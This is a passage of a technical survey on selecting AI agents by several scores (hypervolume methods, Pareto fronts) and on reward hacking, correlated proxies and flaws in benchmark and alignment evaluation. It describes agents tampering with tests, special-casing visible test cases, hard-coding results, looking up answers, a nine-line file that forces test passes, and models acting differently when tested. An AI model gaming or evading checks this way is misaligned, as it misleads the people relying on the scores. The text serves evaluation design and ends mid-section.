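For a single candidate, the hypervolume is the product of its margins over the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0, 0), C, the agent that tampers with the tests, has a hypervolume of 99 × 55 × 20 = 108,900, compared with 523,600 for B and 459,000 for D. If C's safety score fell from 20 to 1, its hypervolume would shrink to 5,445, because one near-zero margin makes the product small.

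Ranking single candidates by this product is similar to ranking them by SFELLA, the curve that Smith and colleagues tested. With a reference point of −1 on every objective and no negative scores, the two rankings are identical, because a sum of logarithms puts candidates in the same order as the product. The product also shares a fault with the lowest-score rule. F, the honest but expensive agent with scores of 99, 5 and 70, has a volume of only 34,650, less than C's.

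In the set B, C and D, the exclusive contributions measured from (0, 0, 0) are 154,000 for B, 72,900 for D and 15,400 for C. Only C has an accuracy score above 85, so it alone covers a box of 14 × 55 × 20. Only B has an economy score above 60, which gives it a box of 70 × 25 × 88. If one of the three must be removed, it is C, this time because of its low safety score.

### One round of SMS-EMOA

Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich (2006), in *SMS-EMOA*, built a search algorithm on this idea. One round goes as follows:

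1. The algorithm creates one new candidate from the current population and adds it to the pool.
2. It sorts the pool into numbered fronts, as NSGA-II does.
3. It calculates the exclusive contribution of each candidate on the worst front, counting only that front's members.
4. It discards the candidate with the smallest contribution.

SMS-EMOA uses hypervolume where NSGA-II uses crowding distance. If the reference point is fixed, the hypervolume of SMS-EMOA's population cannot fall from one round to the next.

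Suppose the population is A, B, C and E, and the new candidate is D. B, C and D make up the first front, A is alone on the second and E is alone on the third, so the algorithm removes E. It would probably remove A in the next round. It compares C with B and D by volume only after it has removed A and E, the two honest agents that other agents dominate.

No reference point can give A a larger hypervolume than D, because A's box lies entirely inside D's. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that if one set strictly dominates another, its hypervolume is always larger, a property they call unique to indicators based on hypervolume. This is usually an advantage, but here it rewards D for a lead that comes from special-casing the visible tests. The exploit also makes D less likely to be removed. If A took D's place beside B and C, it would contribute 51,400,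 about 30% less than D does.

With only two objectives, SMS-EMOA always keeps the candidates at the two ends of the front. If the team scored the agents on accuracy and safety alone, the front would be C and D, and the algorithm would keep both.

### The reference point as a hidden weighting

Moving the safety part of the reference point from 0 to −100 adds 100 to every agent's safety margin, which makes C's margin six times as large but only about doubles those of B and D. The contributions become 329,000 for B, 92,400 for C and 80,400 for D, so D is now dropped before C. C and D swap order when the safety reference is about −83.

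This implicitly changes the weights on the objectives. With the reference point at (0, 0, 0), one more point of safety would increase C's own volume by 5% and one more point of accuracy would increase it by about 1%, so a point of safety is worth about five points of accuracy. With the safety reference at −100, it is worth only about 0.8 points. A team could make this change without noticing, for example by adding 100 to every safety score to avoid negative numbers while leaving the reference point at zero.

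As the reference point moves farther away on all three objectives, the contributions depend less on overall quality. Their ratios approach those of the agents' leads on their best objectives, which are 25 points of economy for B, 14 points of accuracy for C and 2 points of safety for D. Once the reference point is at about −85 or lower on every objective, D is always removed first. Selecting by hypervolume with a very distant reference point therefore again keeps the agents that lead on some objective by a wide margin, and C's safety score hardly matters.

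A close reference point instead works like a set of thresholds. With the safety reference at 70, C's box has no volume, so C contributes nothing to the hypervolume, however accurate it is.

To spare users from choosing a reference point, Beume and colleagues had SMS-EMOA reset it in every round when there are three or more objectives. The new point is one unit worse than the worst current value on each objective. Hypervolume has an advantage over a weighted sum because it gives the same ranking whatever units the scores are in, as long as the reference point is converted with them. But SMS-EMOA's step stays at one unit when the units change, so it is small on a scale from 0 to 100 and huge on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows of this table apply the rule to B, C and D, with every reference point and volume converted to the 0–100 scale.

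| Choice of reference point | Position | B | C | D | First to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 154,000 | 15,400 | 72,900 | C |
| Lower for safety | (0, 0, −100) | 329,000 | 92,400 | 80,400 | D |
| SMS-EMOA, scores from 0 to 100 | (69, 54, 19) | 1,725 | 14 | 6,387 | C |
| SMS-EMOA, scores from 0 to 1 | (−30, −45, −80) | 420,000 | 140,000 | 138,750 | D |

When scores run from 0 to 100, the rule assigns C almost no value because C is worst on two objectives. The rule narrowly keeps C and drops D if the same scores are recorded from 0 to 1.

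In *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen describe the reference point as determining where a search concentrates and which parts of the front it covers. They also warn that hypervolume alone gives little information about how well a set covers the front. The choice of reference point doesn't always matter, though. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) describes a three-objective case in which every sufficiently distant reference point gives the same best set.

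Researchers have disagreed about which candidates hypervolume favours. In *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, Auger, Bader and colleagues list earlier claims that it prefers convex parts of a front, that it prefers the ends, and that it spreads candidates out well. They show that for some two-objective fronts, the set with the largest hypervolume leaves out the ends whatever finite reference point is used. This happens when giving up a tiny amount of one objective at the end of the front brings a disproportionate gain on the other, so a point slightly further in always adds more hypervolume. Selecting by hypervolume would then remove both exploits and honest specialists at that end.

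Auger and colleagues study a weighted hypervolume that lets designers state their preferences openly. It multiplies the volume of each part of score space by a weight before adding up the total. A team could give very little weight to the region where safety is below 70, and C would then contribute little regardless of the reference point. The weights must be positive everywhere, so the measure still agrees with dominance and D still beats A.

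### The cost of many objectives

The total volume for three agents is the sum of their three boxes, minus the three overlaps between pairs, plus the overlap of all three. For 50 candidates, the same formula has more than $10^{15}$ terms. Better algorithms avoid most of that work, but the time still rises steeply with the number of objectives. The best general method that Allmendinger and colleagues cite takes time roughly proportional to $N^{m/3}$ for $N$ candidates and $m$ objectives. With ten objectives, doubling the number of candidates multiplies the time by about ten.

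Guerreiro and colleagues report that even identifying the point that contributes the least hypervolume is #P-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do it efficiently for an arbitrary number of objectives. Choosing the best subset of a given size is NP-hard with three or more objectives.

The usual way around this is to estimate the volume by sampling. A program places random points in a box that encloses all the candidates and counts how many fall in each candidate's exclusive region. A sample of 1,000 points is enough to rank B, C and D reliably. With the reference point at zero, on average about 203 of them would land in B's region, 96 in D's and 20 in C's.

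Allmendinger and colleagues compared sampling with exact calculation on sets of 1,000 candidates. Exact calculation was faster with four objectives and took about as long with six. Sampling was clearly faster only with eight or ten. Its advantage also depends on how precise the estimate must be, since making it five times as precise takes about 25 times as long.

*HypE* (Bader and Zitzler, 2008) introduced a search algorithm that uses such estimates. To choose parents, HypE divides the total volume among the candidates. Each candidate gets all of the space that only it dominates, half of the space that it and one other candidate dominate, and so on. For the three agents, this gives B 52% of the volume, D 40% and C 8%. HypE then draws two candidates at random and uses the one with the larger share as a parent, so C would rarely be chosen, but GEPA's rule gives all three an equal chance.

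To choose survivors, HypE estimates how much volume the set would lose, on average, if a candidate were removed along with a random selection of the others. This helps when several candidates must be removed, because two similar candidates each look dispensable while the other is present. In tests on 100,000 random sets of ten, where five candidates had to be removed one at a time, HypE's measure found the best remaining set 59.8% of the time, compared with 44.5% for ordinary exclusive contributions. Removing all five at once without recalculating reduced those figures to 16.9% and 3.4%.

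The size of this benefit depends on the number of samples. In a test with ten candidates and three objectives, 74% of pairs were ordered correctly with 100 samples, 90% with 1,000 and 97% with 10,000. With too few samples, HypE behaves more like random selection.

Bader and Zitzler then compared seven algorithms on 17 test problems, each with 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 25 and 50 objectives. For each algorithm, they counted how many of the others did significantly better in each case. This count averaged about 0.6 for HypE, 3.5 for NSGA-II and 5.3 for a version that chose at random within fronts. HypE had the best average at every number of objectives except two.

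This is good evidence that selection pressure can persist as the number of objectives grows. However, Bader and Zitzler measured success by hypervolume, which HypE tries to maximize and NSGA-II doesn't. The test problems also contained no exploits to reject, and using 50 objectives requires setting 50 coordinates for the reference point.

### IBEA and R2

IBEA, which Zitzler and Künzli introduced in 2004, compares candidates in pairs. One common version finds the smallest number of points that a rival would have to add to each of its scores to match or beat a candidate on all of them. If that number is small for any rival, the candidate is nearly redundant and the algorithm is likely to discard it. In Bader and Zitzler's comparison, this version came closest to HypE among the established algorithms, averaging about 1.4, and beat HypE on six of the 17 problems.

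For B, C and D, the smallest numbers are 25, 14 and 15, so IBEA discards C first, by a margin of one point. C's safety score doesn't affect this, because a rival needs extra points only on objectives where C is ahead. If A replaced D, the numbers would be 25 for B, 19 for C and 10 for A. IBEA would then discard A, the honest, balanced agent, and keep C, which tampers with the tests, even if C's safety score were 0.

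R2 scores a set of solutions using many different weightings of the objectives, much as MOEA/D does. For each weighting, it uses the Chebyshev rule to pick the best solution and measures that solution's shortfall from the target. The score is the average shortfall, so lower is better. With many objectives, R2 takes much less computation than exact hypervolume, and researchers have also developed a version that approximates hypervolume.

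The trade-offs R2 favors are easier to see because its weights are explicit. Suppose a team uses four sets of weights: one equal, and three that each give 0.8 to a different objective and 0.1 to each of the others. If the target is the best score on each objective, removing C worsens the average by 1.05 and removing D worsens it by 0.43, so D is removed first. If the team dropped the set that emphasizes accuracy, C would add nothing and would be removed first.

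### Hypervolume as a training signal

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses hypervolume to train language models. Its method, ParetoPO, trains agents that can call a tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. It rewards them separately for answering correctly and for using the tool efficiently.

In the first stage, ParetoPO adds the rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After each training step, it scores the model on validation questions and calculates how much hypervolume the result adds to the best results so far. The reference point is the starting model's own scores, so a new version adds volume only if it improves on the starting model in both accuracy and efficiency. The method smooths this gain over time and multiplies the combined reward by

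$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\text{smoothed gain}).$$

Li, Qian and colleagues describe this as adjusting the reward weights, but the multiplier applies to the whole sum and leaves the balance between the two rewards unchanged. In the published algorithm, every answer in a training step also gets the same multiplier. ParetoPO trains with GRPO, which cancels out any multiplier shared by a whole group of rewards. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, the hypervolume signal should have almost no effect.

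In the second stage, ParetoPO sorts each group of answers into Pareto fronts and gives answers on better fronts a larger advantage. Within a front, the weighted sum makes a smaller difference to the advantage. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

| Model and test | Trained on accuracy alone | MO-GRPO | ParetoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 77.8% (2.1) | 71.2% (2.0) | 80.0% (0.9) |
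| 7B, MATH500 | 82.2% (2.2) | 80.8% (1.9) | 84.6% (1.2) |
| 3B, Natural Questions | 40.4% (1.4) | 41.2% (1.8) | 48.0% (0.9) |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 39.9% (1.7) | 41.5% (1.4) | 50.1% (0.9) |

ParetoPO was more accurate than the other methods in all four comparisons and used fewer tool calls. Little of this improvement seems to come from hypervolume. With fixed weights instead of the hypervolume signal, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model on MATH500 and from 48.0% to 47.3% for the 3B model on Natural Questions. Without the Pareto-ranking stage, it fell to 76.3% and 46.1%. The choice of weights also mattered, since weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for efficiency reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 71.5%.

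Li, Qian and colleagues did not test for specification gaming. Unlike the models in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, their models didn't give up correct answers to earn the easier reward, but the design of the efficiency reward makes that exploit harder. Its target is the fewest tool calls that have led to a correct answer, and it penalizes using fewer calls as well as more. If the target is one call, an agent that guesses without using the tool earns only about half of the efficiency reward. The experiments had no third measure that was left out of training, so they can't show whether models trained with ParetoPO would have learned an exploit that kept both accuracy and efficiency high.

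## Exploits that raise every score and harms that no score measures

If a coding agent found a trick that raised its accuracy, economy and safety scores to 99, it would beat A, B, C, D and E under every rule described so far. It would dominate all five, have the highest weighted sum and the highest minimum score, and cover the most hypervolume. Selection rules differ only in how they use the scores, so changing the rule doesn't help when all the scores are wrong in the same direction. A harm that none of the scores reflects can't affect the selection under any rule.

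Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the first point for a panel of AI judges. They treat the score $s_j$ that judge $j$ gives an answer as the answer's true quality $q$ plus that judge's error $e_j$. Now pick any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer. Adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged:

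$$s_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

A panel of judges that overrates an answer by 30 points produces the same scores as an accurate panel judging an answer that is 30 points better. The judges also agree equally closely in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. To tell the two cases apart, designers need either outside information, such as a verified answer, or an assumption about how the judges err.

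### Ten scores may be fewer than ten checks

Suppose ten checks each miss an exploit half the time. If they miss independently, all ten miss it with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If they share one flaw and always fail together, all ten miss it half the time, even though a table of results would still have ten columns.

A weakness shared by every check can account for most of the exploits that they all miss, even if few exploits use it. Suppose 10% of exploits use a weakness common to all ten checks, and each check independently misses about 44% of the others, so each check misses half of all exploits. All ten then miss about 10% of exploits, a hundred times as many as if their misses were independent. Adding ten more checks with the same weakness would still leave about 10% undetected. Yet the correlation between the misses of any two checks is only 0.11, which most people would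 consider low.

Correlations between pairs of checks don't determine how often all the checks miss together, a point that Afrin and Shihab credit to work by Josef Chen on combining language models. For example, suppose two checks each miss independently half the time, and a third misses exactly when the first two give the same result. All three then miss together a quarter of the time. If the third instead misses exactly when the first two differ, the three never miss together. Every pair of checks is independent in both cases.

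For graded scores, Afrin and Shihab use a formula for the effective number of judges. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. The correlation here is between the judges' errors. Accurate judges will have highly correlated scores simply because they are all right.

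In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is rough because they had to measure the judges' errors against another model's scores. The real figure could be higher, because random noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all the judges share, or lower if the model makes the same mistakes as the judges.

Shared errors matter more when the top answer is chosen from more candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error, then the panel's average score overstates the quality of the top scorer among $K$ answers by at most $\sqrt{2v \ln K}$ on average. The table applies this limit to judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

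| Panel | Best of 10 answers | Best of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 21 points | 37 points |
| Ten judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | 16 points | 28 points |
| Ten independent judges | 7 points | 12 points |

### Harms outside the measurements

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a robot that optimizes an objective covering only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People always want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

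This argument also applies to separate scores. The robot could use the freed resources to improve every measured attribute. The new state would then rank higher by a Pareto comparison, by a weighted sum and by the lowest-score rule.

An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't imply disaster. A second theorem shows that the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad if pushing the world too far in any direction eventually makes it impossible or undesirable, and if at least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough. The first condition usually holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes any two of these, overall value eventually drops below where it started.

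Suppose this model has four attributes that start at 3 and can't total more than 12. An attribute at level $s$ does $e^{-s}$ of harm, so each further drop does more harm than the last, and no attribute can fall below −5. The total harm starts at 0.2. Optimizing only two of the attributes drives the other two to −5 and raises the total to about 297. Measuring and optimizing a third keeps it from falling and halves the total to about 148. But if the last unmeasured attribute could fall to −10, the total would be about 22,000. In this example, the harm depends more on how far an unmeasured attribute can fall than on how many attributes are unmeasured.

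Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that designers don't need a complete list of measures if the robot leaves every unmeasured attribute unchanged. If people also keep revising the objective, the robot can reach the best possible state while optimizing only two attributes at a time. However, people must know at each step which attributes matter most and least, and it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of things unchanged.

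Even a complete list of attributes may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model to an agent that cares about all the attributes humans care about, and finds conditions under which the agent's objective can still be catastrophic. In a simpler example, the agent most values the state that humans value least. The outcome varies under weak optimization, but strong optimization makes that state almost certain.

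### When a higher score can mean a worse system

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that earns one point of true reward for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, even though the kitchen still doesn't count. The new proxy sometimes scores two options equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

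But a proxy that covers every room can still be hackable. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, but the proxy gives one point for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, even though the kitchen is really worth 3 points and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5.

The fix also fails if the robot has more options. Suppose each room is again worth one point, and the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

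Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the robot can adjust some policy slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

Their results are better for a finite list of policies, where an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, because the theorem fails when the policies differ along only one line. With two policies of different value, for example, a proxy that separates them must either rank them correctly or reverse them. Choosing from a table of finished systems is therefore safer in principle than training on a proxy. But the theorem shows only that a suitable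 proxy exists, and designers would need to know the true ranking to be sure they had found one.

These theorems compare one proxy with one true reward, but the example also applies to Pareto comparisons of several scores. If the true reward is a sum of the measured rewards with positive weights, a policy that dominates another is better under the true reward, even if nobody knows the weights. But if the attic and bedroom have separate scores and the kitchen has none, cleaning the attic on half of all days scores (0.5, 0), which dominates the (0, 0) for cleaning the kitchen every day. Adding a separate kitchen score would remove this dominance. Pareto comparisons therefore remove the need for correct weights, though they rank fewer pairs of policies as scores are added, and designers still have to measure everything that matters.

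Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is strict. It counts any reversal, however small, including those that no realistic search would find, so a hackable proxy may still work well in practice.

### Measures that work only in familiar conditions

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a more practical standard. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

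In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is mostly average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

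Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Let $r$ be the correlation, let $G$ be the gain on the proxy in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

also in standard deviations. The proof requires that the new policy never do anything that the base policy never does. For a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1.44, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is slightly below zero, so the policy might have become worse.

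An extra measure can help by raising the correlation with true quality. If four measures each have a correlation of 0.5 with it and their errors are independent and equally large, their average has a correlation of 0.76. If they all make the same errors, the correlation stays at 0.5. Neither figure covers behaviour outside the base policy's experience, where a new exploit is likely to be.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their theory in five environments, and training on the proxy alone reduced the true reward in all of them. Adding a penalty for departing from the base policy raised the true reward above the base policy's in every environment. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the true reward was about −73,000 for the base policy, −599,000 after training on the proxy alone and −48,000 with the penalty. But Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest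 true reward, and designers who don't know the true reward can't choose it that way.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. They consider every true reward that would have a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, and train for the best result under the worst of them. In standard deviations, this worst result is

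$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

With the same gain, departure and correlation of 0.8 as before, it guarantees an improvement of 0.40 instead of 0.35. The guarantee again covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. Outside that behaviour, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be.

The table compares the true rewards from their experiments. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

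| Environment | Reference policy | Laidlaw's method | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method did better than the reference policy in all five environments, but it beat Laidlaw's method in only two. It did much better than Laidlaw's method on the worst-case reward, which it optimizes. For insulin treatment, it scored −1.7 standard deviations, compared with −27.5 for Laidlaw's method. Part of that improvement came from estimating departures from the reference policy more accurately, since the same change to Laidlaw's method raised its score to −8.8.

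The method also depends on a good guess at the correlation. In the tomato environment, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Training with an assumed correlation of 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but assuming 0.7 gave a reward of 0.16, far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case result and acknowledge that there is no principled way to set it when the true correlation is unknown.

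They also tried a version that assumes the designers know which features make up the true reward but not their weights. Its advantage shrank when the test included features missing from the proxy. The general version, which doesn't make this assumption, lost very little.

All of these experiments used a single proxy. In principle, more proxies would narrow the range of possible true rewards. A proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward under the reference policy accounts for 25% of the true reward's variation. Two such proxies account for 50% if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 25% if one is a copy of the other.

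### Reward models that make the same mistakes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining the scores of five reward models into an ensemble would prevent hacking. In some ensembles, the models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in later training. In others, each model was pretrained separately, with a different random start and a different sample of text.

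The more varied ensembles worked better. When a single reward model was used to pick the best of many candidate summaries, the pick scored higher than the original system's summary on a larger reward model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining. Averaging the five scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score generally did worse.

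But Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that worked on every reward model in the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Training a summarizer for quality doubled the length of its summaries and led it to copy longer stretches of the source. Training for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries that left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. The reward models had all learned similar associations from the same data and kept applying them to answers unlike any in that data.

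Using evaluators from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve maths problems from the average score given by four evaluators: itself, a Llama model, a SmolLM model and a Mistral model. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the average score kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining the scores of five judges. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and the judges' scores were used to pick one answer per problem. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. The plain average of the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, the lowest-score rule for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. None of the rules was clearly better than the plain average. Using five judges instead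 of one improved the choice of answers and reduced overrating, but the five judges together still missed the correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

### Where shared errors come from

A shared grader is one common reason an exploit can raise every score. In *Rubric Dropout*, one judge marked every criterion. Separate graders can also share a weakness if they were trained on the same examples. Tests can also share a harness, the program that runs them and records the results. An agent that can alter the harness can change every score at once, whatever the tests measure.

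General capability can also make scores rise together when they are supposed to measure different things. Suppose ten safety benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.9 with general capability across a set of models. Any two would then have a correlation of about 0.81, even if nothing else connected them. Capability would account for 81% of the variation in each score, so a table of the ten scores would mostly rank the models by capability. This would be a problem if the benchmarks were meant to measure honesty or restraint, because a more capable model may not be more honest or restrained.

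High overall correlations can also make a measure look more useful than it is. Afrin and Shihab describe work by Eddie Landesberg on 5,000 prompts, in which an AI judge's overall agreement with the correct labels greatly overstated its ability to pick the best of four answers. The agreement came mostly from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Similarly, a safety benchmark might separate weak models from strong ones but be little help in determining which of two equally capable models is safer.

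A model may also detect that it is being tested. It could then behave well on every test, however varied the tests are, and behave differently in ordinary use.

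## What this means for alignment evaluation suites

An alignment evaluation suite is a collection of tests for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users, sabotaging work or helping with misuse. The suite is only a measurement tool if nobody acts on the results. It becomes a selection device when developers use the results to choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), adjust training until the scores improve, or decide whether to release a model.

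Choosing among checkpoints can make a test unreliable even if no model cheats. Suppose five checkpoints are exactly at the pass mark on a safety test, so each passes half the time through measurement error alone. A developer who releases whichever one passes has a 97% chance of finding one that does, although none is safer than the others. Tuning carries a further risk because it changes the models. If a developer drops every training method that leads to detected deception, the remaining methods may produce honest models or models whose deception the tests miss.

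*OWE-Bench* shows how far people can trust scores that AI models use to guide their work. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at 26 engineering tasks. They could test their work on some cases but never saw the hidden cases that determined the final score. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers scored the finished work on both sets. Picking the attempt with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the best hidden score. But the visible scores were 18 points higher than the hidden ones on average.

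The visible scores were therefore useful for ranking attempts but badly overstated their quality. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two checkpoints, but a release threshold also depends on the scores being accurate. The three strongest models would score 64 instead of 48 on the visible cases, so they would meet a minimum of 60 only if the developer used those cases.

Even the ranking can be wrong when a model has fitted its work closely to the visible cases. Gemini 4 Argon's visible scores were 35 points above its hidden ones, which moved it from eighth place on hidden scores to fifth on visible scores. On three computer-aided design tasks, its attempt with the best visible score did no better on the hidden cases than a randomly chosen attempt.

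### What several scores have caught and missed

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The leaderboard reports accuracy and cost separately and marks the Pareto front for each benchmark.

On average, less than a third of the models were on the front for accuracy and cost, and the most expensive model reached it on only one benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. These fronts are stricter than the usual definition because Kapoor and colleagues left out any model that a user could match by splitting tasks at random between two other agents. They also counted using no agent, which has zero accuracy and zero cost, as an option.

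Accuracy and cost didn't show how the agents got their answers, so the researchers used language models to search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer online, in the published data set or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Looking up an answer can be cheaper than working it out, in which case the exploit improves both scores on the leaderboard.

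Very different failures also get the same accuracy score. A web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while trying. Some agents in the study used the wrong credit card to book flights. The transcripts also exposed a fault unrelated to the models' behaviour. An agent program supplied with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, contained real test examples in its instructions, and Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the program's results after paying for the runs.

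Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to submit. In GameCraft-Bench, coding agents build video games, and a judge scores each game from recordings of play submitted with it. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge's marks for a boxing game's seven recordings fixed and recalculated the overall score for all 127 possible selections. The full set scored 59.1, and 11 smaller selections scored higher. The best scored 60.7 and left out two training scenes.

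This happens because the benchmark combines marks from different recordings in two ways. For items about how the game works, it takes the best mark from any recording, so an extra recording cannot lower the mark. For items about art, it takes the average, so a plain-looking scene lowers the total. The gain was under two points, but the choice of recordings can matter far more. The same version of another game scored 49.4 with its old recordings and 61.1 with new ones, because the old inputs no longer completed a quest. Each figure came from a single judging pass, so some of the difference may be noise. A developer reporting alignment results makes similar choices about which scenarios, prompts and settings to include.

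### Audits of benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks by trying to cheat on them. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three steps:

1. It works out which parts of the evaluation the tested agent could influence.
2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers stored where the agent can read them.
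3. It writes an exploit that uses only what a model could see and do in a normal test run.

BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix 500 real software problems, the exploit was a nine-line file. The testing program automatically loads this file, which changes each test's reported result to a pass.

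Repairing the flaws was harder than finding them. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But a second BenchJack run found new ones, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10%, and after three rounds BenchJack found no working exploit on two of them. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

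The audit measured how easily an agent could cheat, which is weak evidence of how often agents do. *OWE-Bench* reviewed all 2,912 runs and found exploit attempts in 38 of them (1.3%). No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately and used its own clean copy of the checking code. Before accepting each task, the researchers also told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the work. Such a trial is an easy way to find flaws before a suite influences any decisions.

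### Measurement error on the Pareto front

Small measurement errors can keep a worse model on the Pareto front. Suppose one model is truly 3 points worse than another on every measure, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The better model scores higher on any given measure about 86% of the time. With three measures, the worse model has a 37% chance of scoring higher on at least one, which is enough to prevent the better model from dominating it. With ten measures, the chance is 79%.

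*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. It scores the success and speed of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. To save time, the researchers chose 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark, to represent the whole set. They tested this choice on nine agents, each time leaving the tested agent out of the task selection.

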